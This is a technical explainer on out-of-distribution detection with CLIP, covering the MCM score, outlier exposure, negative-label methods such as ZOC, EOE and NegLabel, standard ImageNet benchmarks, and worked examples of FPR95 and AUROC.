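# Negative labels and negative prompts for outlier detection with vision-language models

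## What does it mean for CLIP to detect an outlier?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier can choose from. A program that sorts pet photographs by breed will also name a breed for a photograph of a teapot, unless it can reject the image. Researchers call images that belong to one of the listed classes in-distribution (ID), and all others OOD images or outliers. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should alert the driver to an unidentified obstacle instead of treating it as an ordinary object.

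Since 2021 much of the research has moved to vision-language models, above all OpenAI's CLIP, which can classify images given only the class names. NegLabel, CLIPN and LoCoOp are three methods for making CLIP reject outliers. NegLabel adds thousands of names of other things to the list of class names, CLIPN uses prompts meaning "not this class", and LoCoOp tunes prompts to match the background regions of ordinary training images less closely. All three adapt an older practice, outlier exposure, in which the classifier trains on a separate collection of unrelated images.

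### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images and their captions in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors with the same number of dimensions. Each training batch contained 32,768 pairs, and the program computed the cosine similarity of every image with every caption in the batch. Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that is higher the more closely two vectors point the same way. Of the roughly one billion combinations in a batch, only 32,768 are true pairs. The training loss fell when each image was most similar to its own caption, and each caption to its own image.

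This kind of training is called contrastive because the loss depends only on comparisons within the batch. An image's true caption has to score higher than the other captions. The loss doesn't set a similarity threshold above which an image and a text count as a match, and this causes much of the difficulty with outliers.

To classify an image, the user puts each class name into a template to make a prompt such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. CLIP compares the image's vector with these vectors and returns the class whose vector is closest. A softmax function converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using its labelled training images.

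However, CLIP can only choose from the names on the list. Their shares add up to 1, so one name must come first, whatever the picture shows. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) gives the example of a task whose only classes are headphone, cat, flamingo and butterfly. A photograph of some other bird will get one of those four labels.

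For CLIP, an outlier is an image that fits none of the class names the user provides, as Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. They note that the older definition, an input from a different distribution than the training data, does not suit a model with pretraining as broad as CLIP's. CLIP has certainly seen birds in its pretraining, but a sparrow is still an outlier in the four-class task. It becomes ID as soon as the user adds "sparrow" to the list, though the model has not changed. A pencil sketch of a cat is also ID, because it has the same class as a photograph of a cat and differs only in style. Such a difference is known as covariate shift.

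### Scores, thresholds and two measures of error

A detector gives each image a score, which should be high for ID images and low for outliers, and accepts the image if the score reaches a threshold. Papers commonly use two measures of how well this works.

Suppose a test has 20 ID images and 10 outliers. Four of the outliers score higher than the five lowest-scoring ID images but lower than the rest, and the other six score lower than every ID image. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Here the threshold accepts 19 ID images and the four high-scoring outliers, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier. The outlier scores higher in 4 × 5 = 20 of the 20 × 10 = 200 possible pairs, so AUROC is 90%. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

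The example shows that a detector can have an excellent-looking AUROC and still let through two in five outliers. FPR95 is closer to what a user would experience, but unlike AUROC, it assumes a correctly set threshold, and setting one requires a sample of ID images.

### Outlier exposure

Before CLIP, one effective way to improve these figures was to include some outliers in the classifier's training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned a trained classifier with a loss of two terms. The first is the usual one, which trains the classifier to give ID images the right label. The second, with a weight of 0.5 in the image experiments, trains it to give every class equal probability on images from an auxiliary set of outliers, so that it learns low confidence on them. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, average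 AUROC on kinds of outlier absent from training rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, though Hendrycks and colleagues define it the other way round, as the share of ID images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The method's drawback is mostly the work of choosing and cleaning the auxiliary set and retraining the classifier with it. The outliers had to be real and varied. ID images with added noise did not work, and a classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The researchers also had to remove images that appeared in the CIFAR datasets. Quantity mattered less, since 50,000 images did nearly as well as the much larger pool. Li and colleagues still list sensitivity to the choice of outliers as a weakness of such methods.

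### The MCM score

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a detector for CLIP that needs neither outliers nor training. They call it maximum concept matching, or MCM. For an image $x$ and $K$ class names, let $s_i(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt for class $i$. The score is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

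The score is the softmax probability of the class whose name is most similar to the image. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the image and returns that name; otherwise it reports an outlier. The score's only setting is the temperature $\tau$, which divides the similarities before the softmax.

The temperature matters because CLIP's similarities lie so close together. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NegLabel, puts matched image-text pairs at around 0.3 and unmatched pairs at around 0.1. With $\tau = 1$, the softmax gives a name at 0.3 only $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times the probability of a name at 0.1. With $\tau = 0.01$, the value CLIP uses to classify, the ratio is $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion.

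A low temperature can make MCM rank images in the wrong order. The following similarities are invented for a task with 1,000 classes. The husky is ID, and its second-closest class name is a breed that looks much the same.

| Image | Best name | Runner-up | Other 998 names | MCM, τ = 0.01 | MCM, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (ID) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.00120 |
| Outlier with one vague match | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.00111 |
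| Outlier a little like everything | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.00106 |

At $\tau = 0.01$, the softmax splits the husky's probability between its own breed and the similar one, so the husky scores below the first outlier. Ranking by the best similarity alone, with no softmax, puts the second outlier first, with 0.29. Only $\tau = 1$ ranks the husky first. The scores in that column are all close to 1/1,000, which is harmless because thresholding depends only on their order.

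When $\tau$ is large compared with the differences between similarities, the score is approximately $\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$, where $s_{\max}$ is the best similarity and $\bar{s}$ the average over all names. The detector then ranks images by how far the best similarity exceeds the average. Ming and colleagues observed that this gap is larger for ID images than for outliers, whose similarities are nearly uniform across the class names. The approximation also explains why they found similar results at any temperature from 0.5 to 100, since changing a large $\tau$ rescales the scores but barely changes their order. This is convenient because the method has no ID images to tune on. A year later, however, Ming and Li wrote that the temperature needs tuning on the task's own data. They treat the same score at CLIP's default temperature as a separate baseline,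 which they call maximum softmax probability (MSP) after an older method. Jiang and colleagues use $\tau = 0.01$ for NegLabel, but that score adds up the probabilities of all the ID names, so splitting probability between two similar breeds does not lower it.

Ming and colleagues also prove that if an outlier's similarities are uniform enough, then for any temperature above a certain bound the softmax version accepts no more outliers than the version without it. For one pair of datasets, with $K = 100$ ID classes, they estimated the bound at about 0.65, below the value of 1 that they use. This estimate is sensitive to the threshold, which they took to be 0.011. The formula divides by $K$ times the threshold, minus 1, which is then only 0.1. A threshold of 0.0105 would have put the bound at about 1.25, and the theorem would no longer cover $\tau = 1$. The measurements on the same pair of datasets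 are better evidence, since the softmax with $\tau = 1$ lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points.

### The standard ImageNet test

Most papers on CLIP and outliers report results on a test that Huang and Li (2021) assembled in *MOS*. ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, supplies the ID images. The outliers come from four other collections:

- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs from 110 classes of plants
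- SUN: 10,000 photographs from 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg
- Places: 10,000 photographs from 50 categories of scene
- Textures: 5,640 images of surface patterns, the whole of that dataset

Huang and Li picked the plant classes and scene categories by hand so that none is also an ImageNet class. They wanted a large test because the small ones then in use made detectors look better than they were. With the older MSP score on an ordinary image classifier, average FPR95 rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as the number of ID classes went from 50 to 1,000. MCM's average FPR95 against the same four outlier sets also rises, from 0.33% with ten ImageNet classes as ID to 32.58% with 100 and 42.74% with all 1,000.

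Ming and colleagues obtained these results on the full test with CLIP-B/16, a mid-sized version of the model and the one most later papers use:

| Outlier set | AUROC, MCM | FPR95, MCM | AUROC, no softmax | FPR95, no softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.61% | 30.91% | 89.31% | 61.66% |
| SUN | 92.57% | 37.59% | 87.43% | 64.39% |
| Places | 89.77% | 44.69% | 85.95% | 63.67% |
| Textures | 86.11% | 57.77% | 71.68% | 86.61% |
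| Average | 90.77% | 42.74% | 83.59% | 69.08% |

MCM's AUROC of about 90.8% and FPR95 of about 43% are the baseline for later methods. Jiang and colleagues reran MCM and got similar figures, 90.82% and 43.93%. The softmax makes a large difference here but not on every task. When the ID task was Oxford-Pet, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the FPR95 was 0.14% with the plain best similarity and 1.70% with MCM.

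Huang and Li's own detector, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet's labelled images, scored 90.11% and 39.97%. MCM came close using only the class names. But the two detectors use different networks, and Huang and Li's had no pretraining beyond ImageNet-1k, so the comparison reflects CLIP's pretraining on 400 million captioned images as much as it reflects the MCM score.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard this test is. They distinguish near outliers, which are similar in meaning to the ID classes (another breed of dog, say), from far ones. Miyai and colleagues consider the outliers in this test far from ImageNet's classes and possibly easy to tell apart from them. Li and colleagues report that some studies count iNaturalist as near and Textures as far. MCM does worst on Textures, the set least like a collection of objects, which doesn't fit neatly with either classification.

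### Zero-shot, few-shot and fully fine-tuned

Papers group detectors by the number of ID images used for training. A fully fine-tuned detector learns from the entire labelled training set of its task, which for ImageNet-1k is about 1.28 million images. A few-shot detector learns from only a few labelled images per class, usually between 1 and 16. Prompt tuning, a common form of few-shot training, keeps both of CLIP's encoders fixed and changes only a few vectors, which replace the words "a photo of a" in front of the class name. Ming and Li used 16 images per class by default, or 16,000 for all of ImageNet-1k.

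A zero-shot detector uses no ID images, either in training or when it runs, but it may be trained on other data. MCM needs no training beyond CLIP's own. CLIPN needs further training on CC-3M, a collection of captioned images, but Miyai and colleagues still count it as zero-shot because those images do not come from the task's ID dataset. Zero-shot methods can therefore differ greatly in how much training they need.

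Another objection, from Li and colleagues, is that the grouping counts only images, while CLIP also takes text. A detector given the names of likely outliers and one given only the names of its own classes both count as zero-shot, though the first has much more information.

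## Can the name of an outlier replace a picture of one?

Outlier exposure requires retraining a classifier on real images of outliers. With CLIP, a user who can name the likely outliers can instead add those names to the labels the model chooses from, so that an outlier image can match one of them rather than an in-distribution (ID) class.

### Using the true names

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced this idea as a very weak form of outlier exposure. Their detector takes $K$ ID names and $L$ outlier names, and CLIP computes the similarity $s_i(x)$ between the image and each of them. A softmax over the whole list gives the score:

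$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+L} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The score is the total probability of the ID names. It approaches 1 when the image matches an ID name much better than any outlier name, and 0 when the reverse is true. The method requires no training and no example images of ID classes or outliers.

Fort and colleagues tested it with CLIP-B/32, a smaller version of the model, on the CIFAR datasets and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

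| ID classes | Outliers | Added names | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, with added names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the 10 class names of CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the 100 class names of CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | "number" | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | "number" | 96.90% | 99.95% |

In the first row, ten words raised AUROC by 25 percentage points, to well above the 85% of the best earlier detector, which had trained on CIFAR-100 images. The task is hard even for people. One of the researchers picked out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of the two datasets by eye and reached an AUROC of about 96%. Part of the difficulty is that the "automobile" class of CIFAR-10 contains many vans, while CIFAR-100 has vans under "bus".

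Pictures still did better than names, though the results aren't directly comparable because they came from different models. The model given pictures had already trained on all of CIFAR-100, and it reached 98.7% with one image of each CIFAR-10 class.

The added words have to describe the outliers. Fort and colleagues also tried a list that can be made without knowing the outliers, by putting "the opposite of" in front of each ID name. AUROC was 61.37% with CIFAR-100 as ID and 71.89% with CIFAR-10, both lower than with the ID names alone.

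The printed formula omits the temperature $\tau$, but its value greatly affects the scores. Suppose CIFAR-100 is ID, the list also has the ten names of CIFAR-10, and every image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own name and 0.20 to each of the other 109. At $\tau = 0.01$, a bus (ID) scores 0.9995 and an automobile (an outlier) 0.0045. At $\tau = 1$, they score 0.9092 and 0.9082, because the sum gives nearly equal weight to all 110 names and the one good match hardly counts. The score then depends mostly on the image's average similarity to the ID names compared with the outlier names. If the bus were 0.015 more similar to each of the ten outlier names, which include "automobile" and "truck", it would score below the automobile. MCM works at $\tau = 1$ because it takes the best match instead of a sum.

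A more basic problem is that the names in these experiments came from the labels of the test set, so the detector was an oracle with information about the outliers that a real system would usually lack. For example, it was given the word "number" when every outlier was a photograph of a number. Fort and colleagues had in mind applications where people know what the outliers will be but have no pictures of them. Such applications surely exist, but they are a special case. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, considered it impractical to assume that the names are known, so they left the method out of their comparisons and proposed generating the names instead.

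### ZOC: words generated from the test image

Esmaeilpour and colleagues' method, ZOC, adds to CLIP a text decoder that writes a caption one word at a time. They trained the decoder on MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, to predict each word of a caption from the output of CLIP's image encoder and the preceding words. They kept CLIP's own weights fixed.

For each test image, ZOC then goes through four steps:

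1. The decoder writes a description of the image.
2. At every position in the description, ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words instead of only the most probable one, and pools them all.
3. It adds the pool to the list of ID names, and CLIP gives every word on the list a probability, as in ordinary classification.
4. The score is the total probability of the generated words, so a high score means an outlier.

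This score is 1 minus Fort and colleagues' score, but uses guessed names instead of true ones. The researchers pooled 35 words per position because a single good caption has too few different nouns.

The guesses can help detect an outlier even when they don't include its correct name. In one example, the ID classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the test image shows a boat. The decoder did not produce the word "boat", but its other words matched the image better than the six ID names did, and ZOC correctly classified the image as an outlier.

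Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC on five small tasks with between 4 and 20 ID classes. Its average AUROC was 91.0%, compared with 87.3% for CLIP scored by its highest softmax probability. The best competitor, a classifier that started from CLIP's weights and was trained on labelled ID images, averaged 89.9%. ZOC beat it on three tasks, tied on TinyImageNet and lost on CIFAR-100 (82.1% against 83.5%). This is a good result for a method that is not trained on ID images, though not quite the large margin over all baselines that the paper reports.

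ZOC performs poorly with 1,000 classes. Jiang and colleagues ran it on the standard ImageNet test and obtained an average AUROC of 81.79% and an FPR95 of 85.19%. MCM, which uses no extra words, reaches about 91% and 44%, so the generated words made detection worse.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the decoder may fail to produce useful outlier names when there are so many ID classes. One of ZOC's errors shows how this can happen. For one photograph of an espresso, which was an ID class, the decoder produced "coffee". Because that word fits the picture well, much of the probability went to the generated words, and the espresso looked like an outlier. ZOC doesn't remove synonyms of the ID names or broader terms for them. A decoder that describes an ID image accurately will tend to produce such words, which take more probability from the correct ID name as the description improves.

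A longer class list makes this worse. With six classes, most ordinary nouns are still free to stand for outliers, but a thousand classes, many of them specific, cover much of what a decoder trained on everyday captions can name. For a husky, the decoder may well write "dog". The Textures result fits this explanation. AUROC was 76.46%, well above chance, but FPR95 was 98.90%. This happens when some ID images score so badly that a threshold accepting 95% of ID images also accepts nearly every outlier.

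The opposite error occurs when an ID name fits an outlier better than any generated word does. For example, images of tractors matched the ID classes "school bus" and "go-kart".

### EOE: names from a language model

*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) moved the guessing to before any test image arrives. Its method, EOE, gives a language model the list of ID classes once per task and asks it for the names of other things. EOE doesn't need a trained decoder, and the names can't depend on the contents of a particular image.

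The request depends on the kind of outlier the user expects:

- For far outliers, the prompt asks the model to summarise the ID classes into broad visual categories, and then to list classes that look like those categories but have no direct relation to them. The summary is what makes the method practical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In the main experiments the model listed 500 names.
- For near outliers, the prompt takes one ID class at a time and asks for things that look similar but belong to a different domain. The main experiments used three names per class.
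- For fine-grained tasks, where outliers belong to the same family as the ID classes, the prompt asks for other members of that family, such as 500 bird species missing from the list.

The main language model was GPT-3.5. Cao and colleagues put the question to it three times for each ID dataset and averaged the results.

EOE has its own score. Let $p_i(x)$ be the softmax probability of name $i$ at $\tau = 1$, computed over the $K$ ID names and the $L$ guessed names together:

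$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \max_{1 \le i \le K} p_i(x) - \beta \max_{K < k \le K+L} p_k(x)$$

The first term is the MCM score with a longer list in the denominator. The second is a penalty for resembling a guessed outlier, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.25 in the main results.

An approximation like the one for MCM shows why the penalty is needed. At $\tau = 1$ the softmax is almost linear, and

$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K+L}\Big[(1-\beta)(1-\bar{s}) + s_{\text{ID}} - \beta\, s_{\text{guess}}\Big]$$

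where $s_{\text{ID}}$ is the best similarity to an ID name, $s_{\text{guess}}$ the best similarity to a guessed name, and $\bar{s}$ the average over all names. Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), the guessed names affect the score only through the average. If the list has 1,500 names and one guess fits an outlier 0.2 better than the rest, the average rises by about 0.0001. The penalty lets that one guess count directly.

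On the standard ImageNet test with CLIP-B/16, Cao and colleagues report these results:

| Outlier set | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, EOE | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, EOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.61% | 97.52% | 30.92% | 12.29% |
| SUN | 92.57% | 95.73% | 37.59% | 20.40% |
| Places | 89.77% | 92.95% | 44.71% | 30.16% |
| Textures | 86.11% | 85.64% | 57.85% | 57.53% |
| Average | 90.77% | 92.96% | 42.77% | 30.09% |

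EOE makes far fewer errors than MCM on plants and scenes but does no better on Textures, probably because a language model asked for things that look like ImageNet's categories will mostly list objects, none of which resembles a surface pattern. The overall improvement also holds for other vision-language models. With GroupViT, for example, average FPR95 fell from 60.38% to 37.16%.

Cao and colleagues also used four smaller datasets of birds, cars, food and pets as ID, with the same outlier sets. EOE's average FPR95 was 0.21%, against 2.68% for MCM and 0.69% for CLIP's highest similarity with no softmax and no extra names. On birds, EOE had 0.12%, MCM 7.10% and the highest similarity 0.19%. Much of EOE's advantage over MCM on these easy tasks therefore doesn't depend on guessing any names.

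A guessed name only has to match the outlier better than every ID name does. In one experiment, the ID classes were the ten in ImageNet-10, such as warplane and container ship, and GPT-3.5 suggested "submarine" as an outlier name. Photographs of steam locomotives, which were outliers, matched "submarine" better than any ID name or other guess, so EOE could reject them.

### What matters in EOE

The weight of the penalty matters most. On the standard ImageNet test with 500 guessed names, average FPR95 was 37.54% with no penalty, 30.09% at $\beta = 0.25$, 28.52% at 0.5 and 32.12% at 1, but the effect varied by dataset. As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 1, FPR95 fell from 24.34% to 7.47% on iNaturalist but rose from 55.87% to 75.04% on Textures. A stronger penalty helps when the guesses resemble the actual outliers, but otherwise it mainly lowers the scores of ID images that look like one of the guesses.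 When ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, a similar set of 20 classes, took turns as ID and outliers, setting $\beta$ to 1 gave an average FPR95 of 31.30%, much worse than MCM's 11.20%. The value of 0.25 is a cautious choice, though 0.5 did better on the standard test.

Guessed names sometimes fit ID images better than the ID names do. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues tried a stricter rule that gives an image the lowest possible score whenever a guessed name matches it better than every ID name. FPR95 was 100% on two of three pairs of datasets. On those pairs, at least 5% of the ID images matched a guessed name best, so the threshold had to drop to the lowest possible score to accept 95% of ID images. EOE removes guesses spelled exactly like an ID name, but not synonyms. When ImageNet-20 was ID, the researchers also had to remove every guess whose cosine similarity to an ID name was above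 0.85.

The instruction to look for *visually similar* things, which the paper presents as central, made a smaller difference. Averaged over the same three pairs, FPR95 was 56.37% with that instruction, 57.98% with an instruction to look for visually dissimilar things, and 60.64% with no visual condition. More names helped a little. On the standard ImageNet test, average FPR95 was 33.36% with 100 names, 32.94% with 300 and 30.09% with 500, and most of the gain from 300 to 500 came from iNaturalist.

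The choice of language model also seems to matter little, at least on an easy task. With ImageNet-10 as ID, Claude 2 and the small LLaMA2-7B both had a lower FPR95 than GPT-3.5. Current models are far stronger than all three and would probably write better lists, but even a perfect language model could not predict which outliers will appear.

EOE needs some prior knowledge of the outliers, though Cao and colleagues call it "OOD-agnostic", meaning that it needs none. To choose well between its three prompts, the user must know whether the outliers will be near or far, which is less than knowing their names. The researchers partly concede this, but EOE still beat MCM in most cases when they used the far prompt for every task. The other limitation they name is that the language model has to understand the ID classes. For very specialised or new classes, they suggest describing the classes in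 the prompt or going back to MCM.

### How far guesses fall short of true names

Cao and colleagues also ran their detector with the true names of the outlier classes, as in Fort and colleagues' oracle. For the standard ImageNet test, they report true-name results only for Places and Textures. The fine-grained row averages four datasets, of birds, cars, food and pets, each with about half of its classes as ID and the rest as outliers. The last column gives the reduction in FPR95 from guessed names as a share of the reduction from true names, which shows how much of the possible improvement the guesses achieve.

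| ID classes and outliers | FPR95, ID names only (MCM) | FPR95, guessed names | FPR95, true names | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, Places | 44.71% | 30.16% | 13.24% | 46% |
| ImageNet-1k, Textures | 57.85% | 57.53% | 24.29% | 1% |
| ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, both directions | 11.20% | 9.07% | 0.20% | 19% |
| Fine-grained, average | 68.72% | 60.52% | 40.01% | 29% |

With the outliers' true names, the detector makes almost no errors on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. CLIP can evidently tell these classes apart, and nearly all of the error with guessed names occurs because the right words are missing from the list. Missing words also cause much of the error on Places and Textures.

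On the fine-grained tasks, however, even the outliers' true names leave an FPR95 of 40%, and 61% for birds alone. CLIP often cannot match a photograph to the right species when given its name, so no list of words will solve the problem by itself. Pictures of the outliers might still help, because a detector trained on them could learn differences that CLIP does not connect with the names.

If CLIP recognises an outlier, its name or a closely related one can largely replace a picture. Five hundred guessed names often include neither, so NegLabel instead adds thousands of words from a dictionary.

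## How does NegLabel use thousands of mined words to reject an image?

Jiang and colleagues' NegLabel takes its negative labels from WordNet, a database that groups tens of thousands of English words by meaning. It discards the words closest to the ID names and uses 10,000 of the rest. It needs no ID images and no training beyond CLIP's own. On the standard ImageNet test, it has an average AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40%, compared with about 91% and 44% for MCM.

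### Mining the words

The candidates are WordNet's nouns and adjectives, about 70,000 by the count of Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*. Jiang and colleagues leave out the other words because most of them have a related noun or adjective, or don't stand for anything specific. Their selection procedure, NegMining, ranks the candidates by distance from the ID names:

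1. CLIP's text encoder turns each ID name and each candidate into a vector.
2. For each candidate, the program computes the cosine similarity with every ID name and reverses its sign, so that a larger number means a greater distance.
3. It takes the 5th percentile of these distances. With 1,000 ID names, this is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest name.
4. It keeps the 10,000 candidates for which this distance is largest.

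The ranking depends on the ID names, so Jiang and colleagues' code repeats it for every new list of classes. Ranking the WordNet words takes a few minutes on one graphics card.

NegLabel uses the 5th percentile of a word's distances to the ID names because a list of classes may include a few odd ones. If it used the minimum distance, a single odd name would rule out every word near it, even words far from all the other classes. The 5th percentile ignores the closest few names. It lowers FPR95 only slightly, from 26.81% to 25.40%, and most of the difference comes from Textures. Any percentile from the 2nd to the 70th keeps FPR95 below 26%.

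The drawback of the percentile is that a word can mean nearly the same as one ID class and still count as far from the list. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, found "blue-eyed african daisy" among the negative labels of a later method that mines words in the same way, although "daisy" is an ImageNet class. ImageNet-1k has very few flowers, so the 50th-closest class to any kind of daisy is probably not a flower.

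Another weakness is that NegMining compares texts only with other texts. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to measure the distance from ID images, but a zero-shot detector has none. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* that CLIP's training matches images with texts, not texts with texts, so a word can be far from an ID name and still fit images of that class. In one example, a picture from the ImageNet class "Triceratops" matches the negative label "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than its own class name.

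Selecting words far from the ID names also excludes some useful ones. CLIP assigned a Textures image of a waffle to the ID class "waffle iron", and "waffle" was not among Chen and colleagues' negative labels. They attribute this to the mining, which discards words similar to ID names. Near outliers generally have this problem because their names are close to ID names. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which tests such outliers, NegLabel has an FPR95 of 80.2% with 5,000 mined words and 33.6% with the outliers' true names.

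### The score

NegLabel scores an image by the total softmax probability of the ID names. Fort and colleagues use the same score, but NegLabel replaces the true outlier names with negative labels and uses a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01.

Suppose the ID names are "dog" and "cat", the negative labels are "fern", "volcano" and "wardrobe", and the image is a photograph of a fern. The similarities in this example are invented.

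| Name | Similarity | Probability, ID names only | Probability, all five names |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (ID) | 0.20 | 73% | 0.012% |
| cat (ID) | 0.19 | 27% | 0.005% |
| fern | 0.29 | – | 99.98% |
| volcano | 0.18 | – | 0.002% |
| wardrobe | 0.17 | – | 0.001% |

Given only the names "dog" and "cat", CLIP labels the fern a dog with a probability of 0.73. Adding the three negative labels reduces the score, which is the total probability of "dog" and "cat", to about 0.0002, so the system rejects the image. Almost all of this drop is due to "fern". With only "volcano" and "wardrobe" as negative labels, the score would be 0.88.

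Only the total probability of the ID names counts, so an outlier can be rejected even if it matches the wrong negative word, as with guessed names. Confusion among the ID names is also harmless. For one ImageNet photograph of a husky in a shark costume, CLIP ranks "great white shark" first and also confuses the husky with an Alaskan malamute. All three are ID names, so NegLabel accepts the image, though with the wrong label. Jiang and colleagues consider this an important advantage of adding up the probabilities, especially when the ID images are sketches or otherwise unusual. On the standard test it makes little difference. Without the grouping described below, the sum has an AUROC of 93.76% and an FPR95 of 28.19%. Using only the most probable ID name gives 93.46% and 27.48%, so its AUROC is slightly worse and its FPR95 slightly better.

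The temperature matters more. FPR95 stays between 25.2% and 26.9% for values from 0.001 to about 0.013, but rises to 39.35% at 0.02 and 58.93% at 0.025. As with the true names, a higher temperature gives more weight to poor matches, of which NegLabel has thousands. Jiang and colleagues' table also lists temperatures between 0.03 and 0.3, with results about as good as at 0.01. That can hardly be right given the poor results at 0.025, so the rows are probably mislabelled.

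Ten thousand extra labels add little computing time. The program encodes them once, before processing any images, and then compares each image's vector with 10,000 more text vectors, which takes about a millisecond per image.

### Averaging over groups

A longer list also makes an ID image more likely to match a negative label by accident. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog", 0.31 with one negative label and much less with everything else. That one label, out of thousands, reduces the score to $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. Real images can score even lower. Ansari and colleagues' photograph of a daisy has a similarity of 0.319 with "daisy" and 0.348 with "blue-eyed african daisy". These two names alone would give it a score of 0.05.

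To limit this effect, NegLabel divides the 10,000 negative labels into 100 groups of 100. It computes a score for each group, using the full list of ID names each time, and averages the scores. With three groups, the dog's scores would be 0.27 in the group with the unlucky label and almost exactly 1 in the other two, for an average of 0.76. With 100 groups, the average would be 0.99.

Averaging raises the scores of outliers too. If "fern", "volcano" and "wardrobe" are each in a separate group, the fern photograph scores 0.0002, 0.91 and 0.96, for an average of 0.62. The dog still scores higher, but by less than before. Grouping therefore helps only if outliers match negative labels in many groups and ID images match them in few. This is plausible with 100 words per group, since a photograph of a fern will also match many other plant names.

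On the standard test, grouping lowers average FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%. The number of groups hardly matters between 50 and 1,000, with FPR95 staying between 25.4% and 25.8%. When Jiang and colleagues picked the 10,000 words at random instead of mining them, grouping had almost no effect (34.82% without it and 34.69% with it). Random words probably match ID images so often that few groups are free of accidental matches.

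### Results on the standard ImageNet test

Jiang and colleagues report these results with CLIP-B/16:

| Outlier set | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, NegLabel | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.59% | 99.49% | 32.20% | 1.91% |
| SUN | 92.25% | 95.49% | 38.80% | 20.53% |
| Places | 90.31% | 91.64% | 46.20% | 35.59% |
| Textures | 86.12% | 90.22% | 58.50% | 43.56% |
| Average | 90.82% | 94.21% | 43.93% | 25.40% |

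NegLabel also did better than eight detectors that Jiang and colleagues made by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's labelled images. The best of them had an FPR95 of 37.93%. True outlier names would have improved NegLabel's results to an AUROC of 96.88% and an FPR95 of 14.69% at the same temperature.

The improvement varies widely between datasets. The detector makes almost no errors on iNaturalist, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to ImageNet having many classes of animals and food while the iNaturalist images all show plants. NegLabel does much better than EOE, which uses 500 guesses from a language model, on plants (1.91% against 12.29%) and textures (43.56% against 57.53%). The two methods perform about equally on SUN, and EOE does better on Places, with 30.16%. For scenes, then, NegLabel's thousands of words seem to work no better than EOE's 500 guesses.

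Some of the remaining errors may arise because the test sets contain images of ImageNet classes. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check of sampled images in which 59.5% of those from Places and 25.6% of those from Textures belonged to an ImageNet class. They extended the check to SUN and found 26.2%. For iNaturalist the figure was only 2.5%. Chen and colleagues give the example of a Places image labelled "ski slope" that shows a man skiing. Because "ski" is an ImageNet class, a detector is right to accept this image, but the test counts that as an error.

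This doesn't mean that NegLabel performs better on Places than its score suggests. It rejects 64% of the images, but if the sample is representative, only about 40% are real outliers, so it must also reject many images that contain an ID class. FPR95 is a poor measure on Places because it counts accepting such an image as an error and rejecting it as a success. The iNaturalist result is the most trustworthy of the four.

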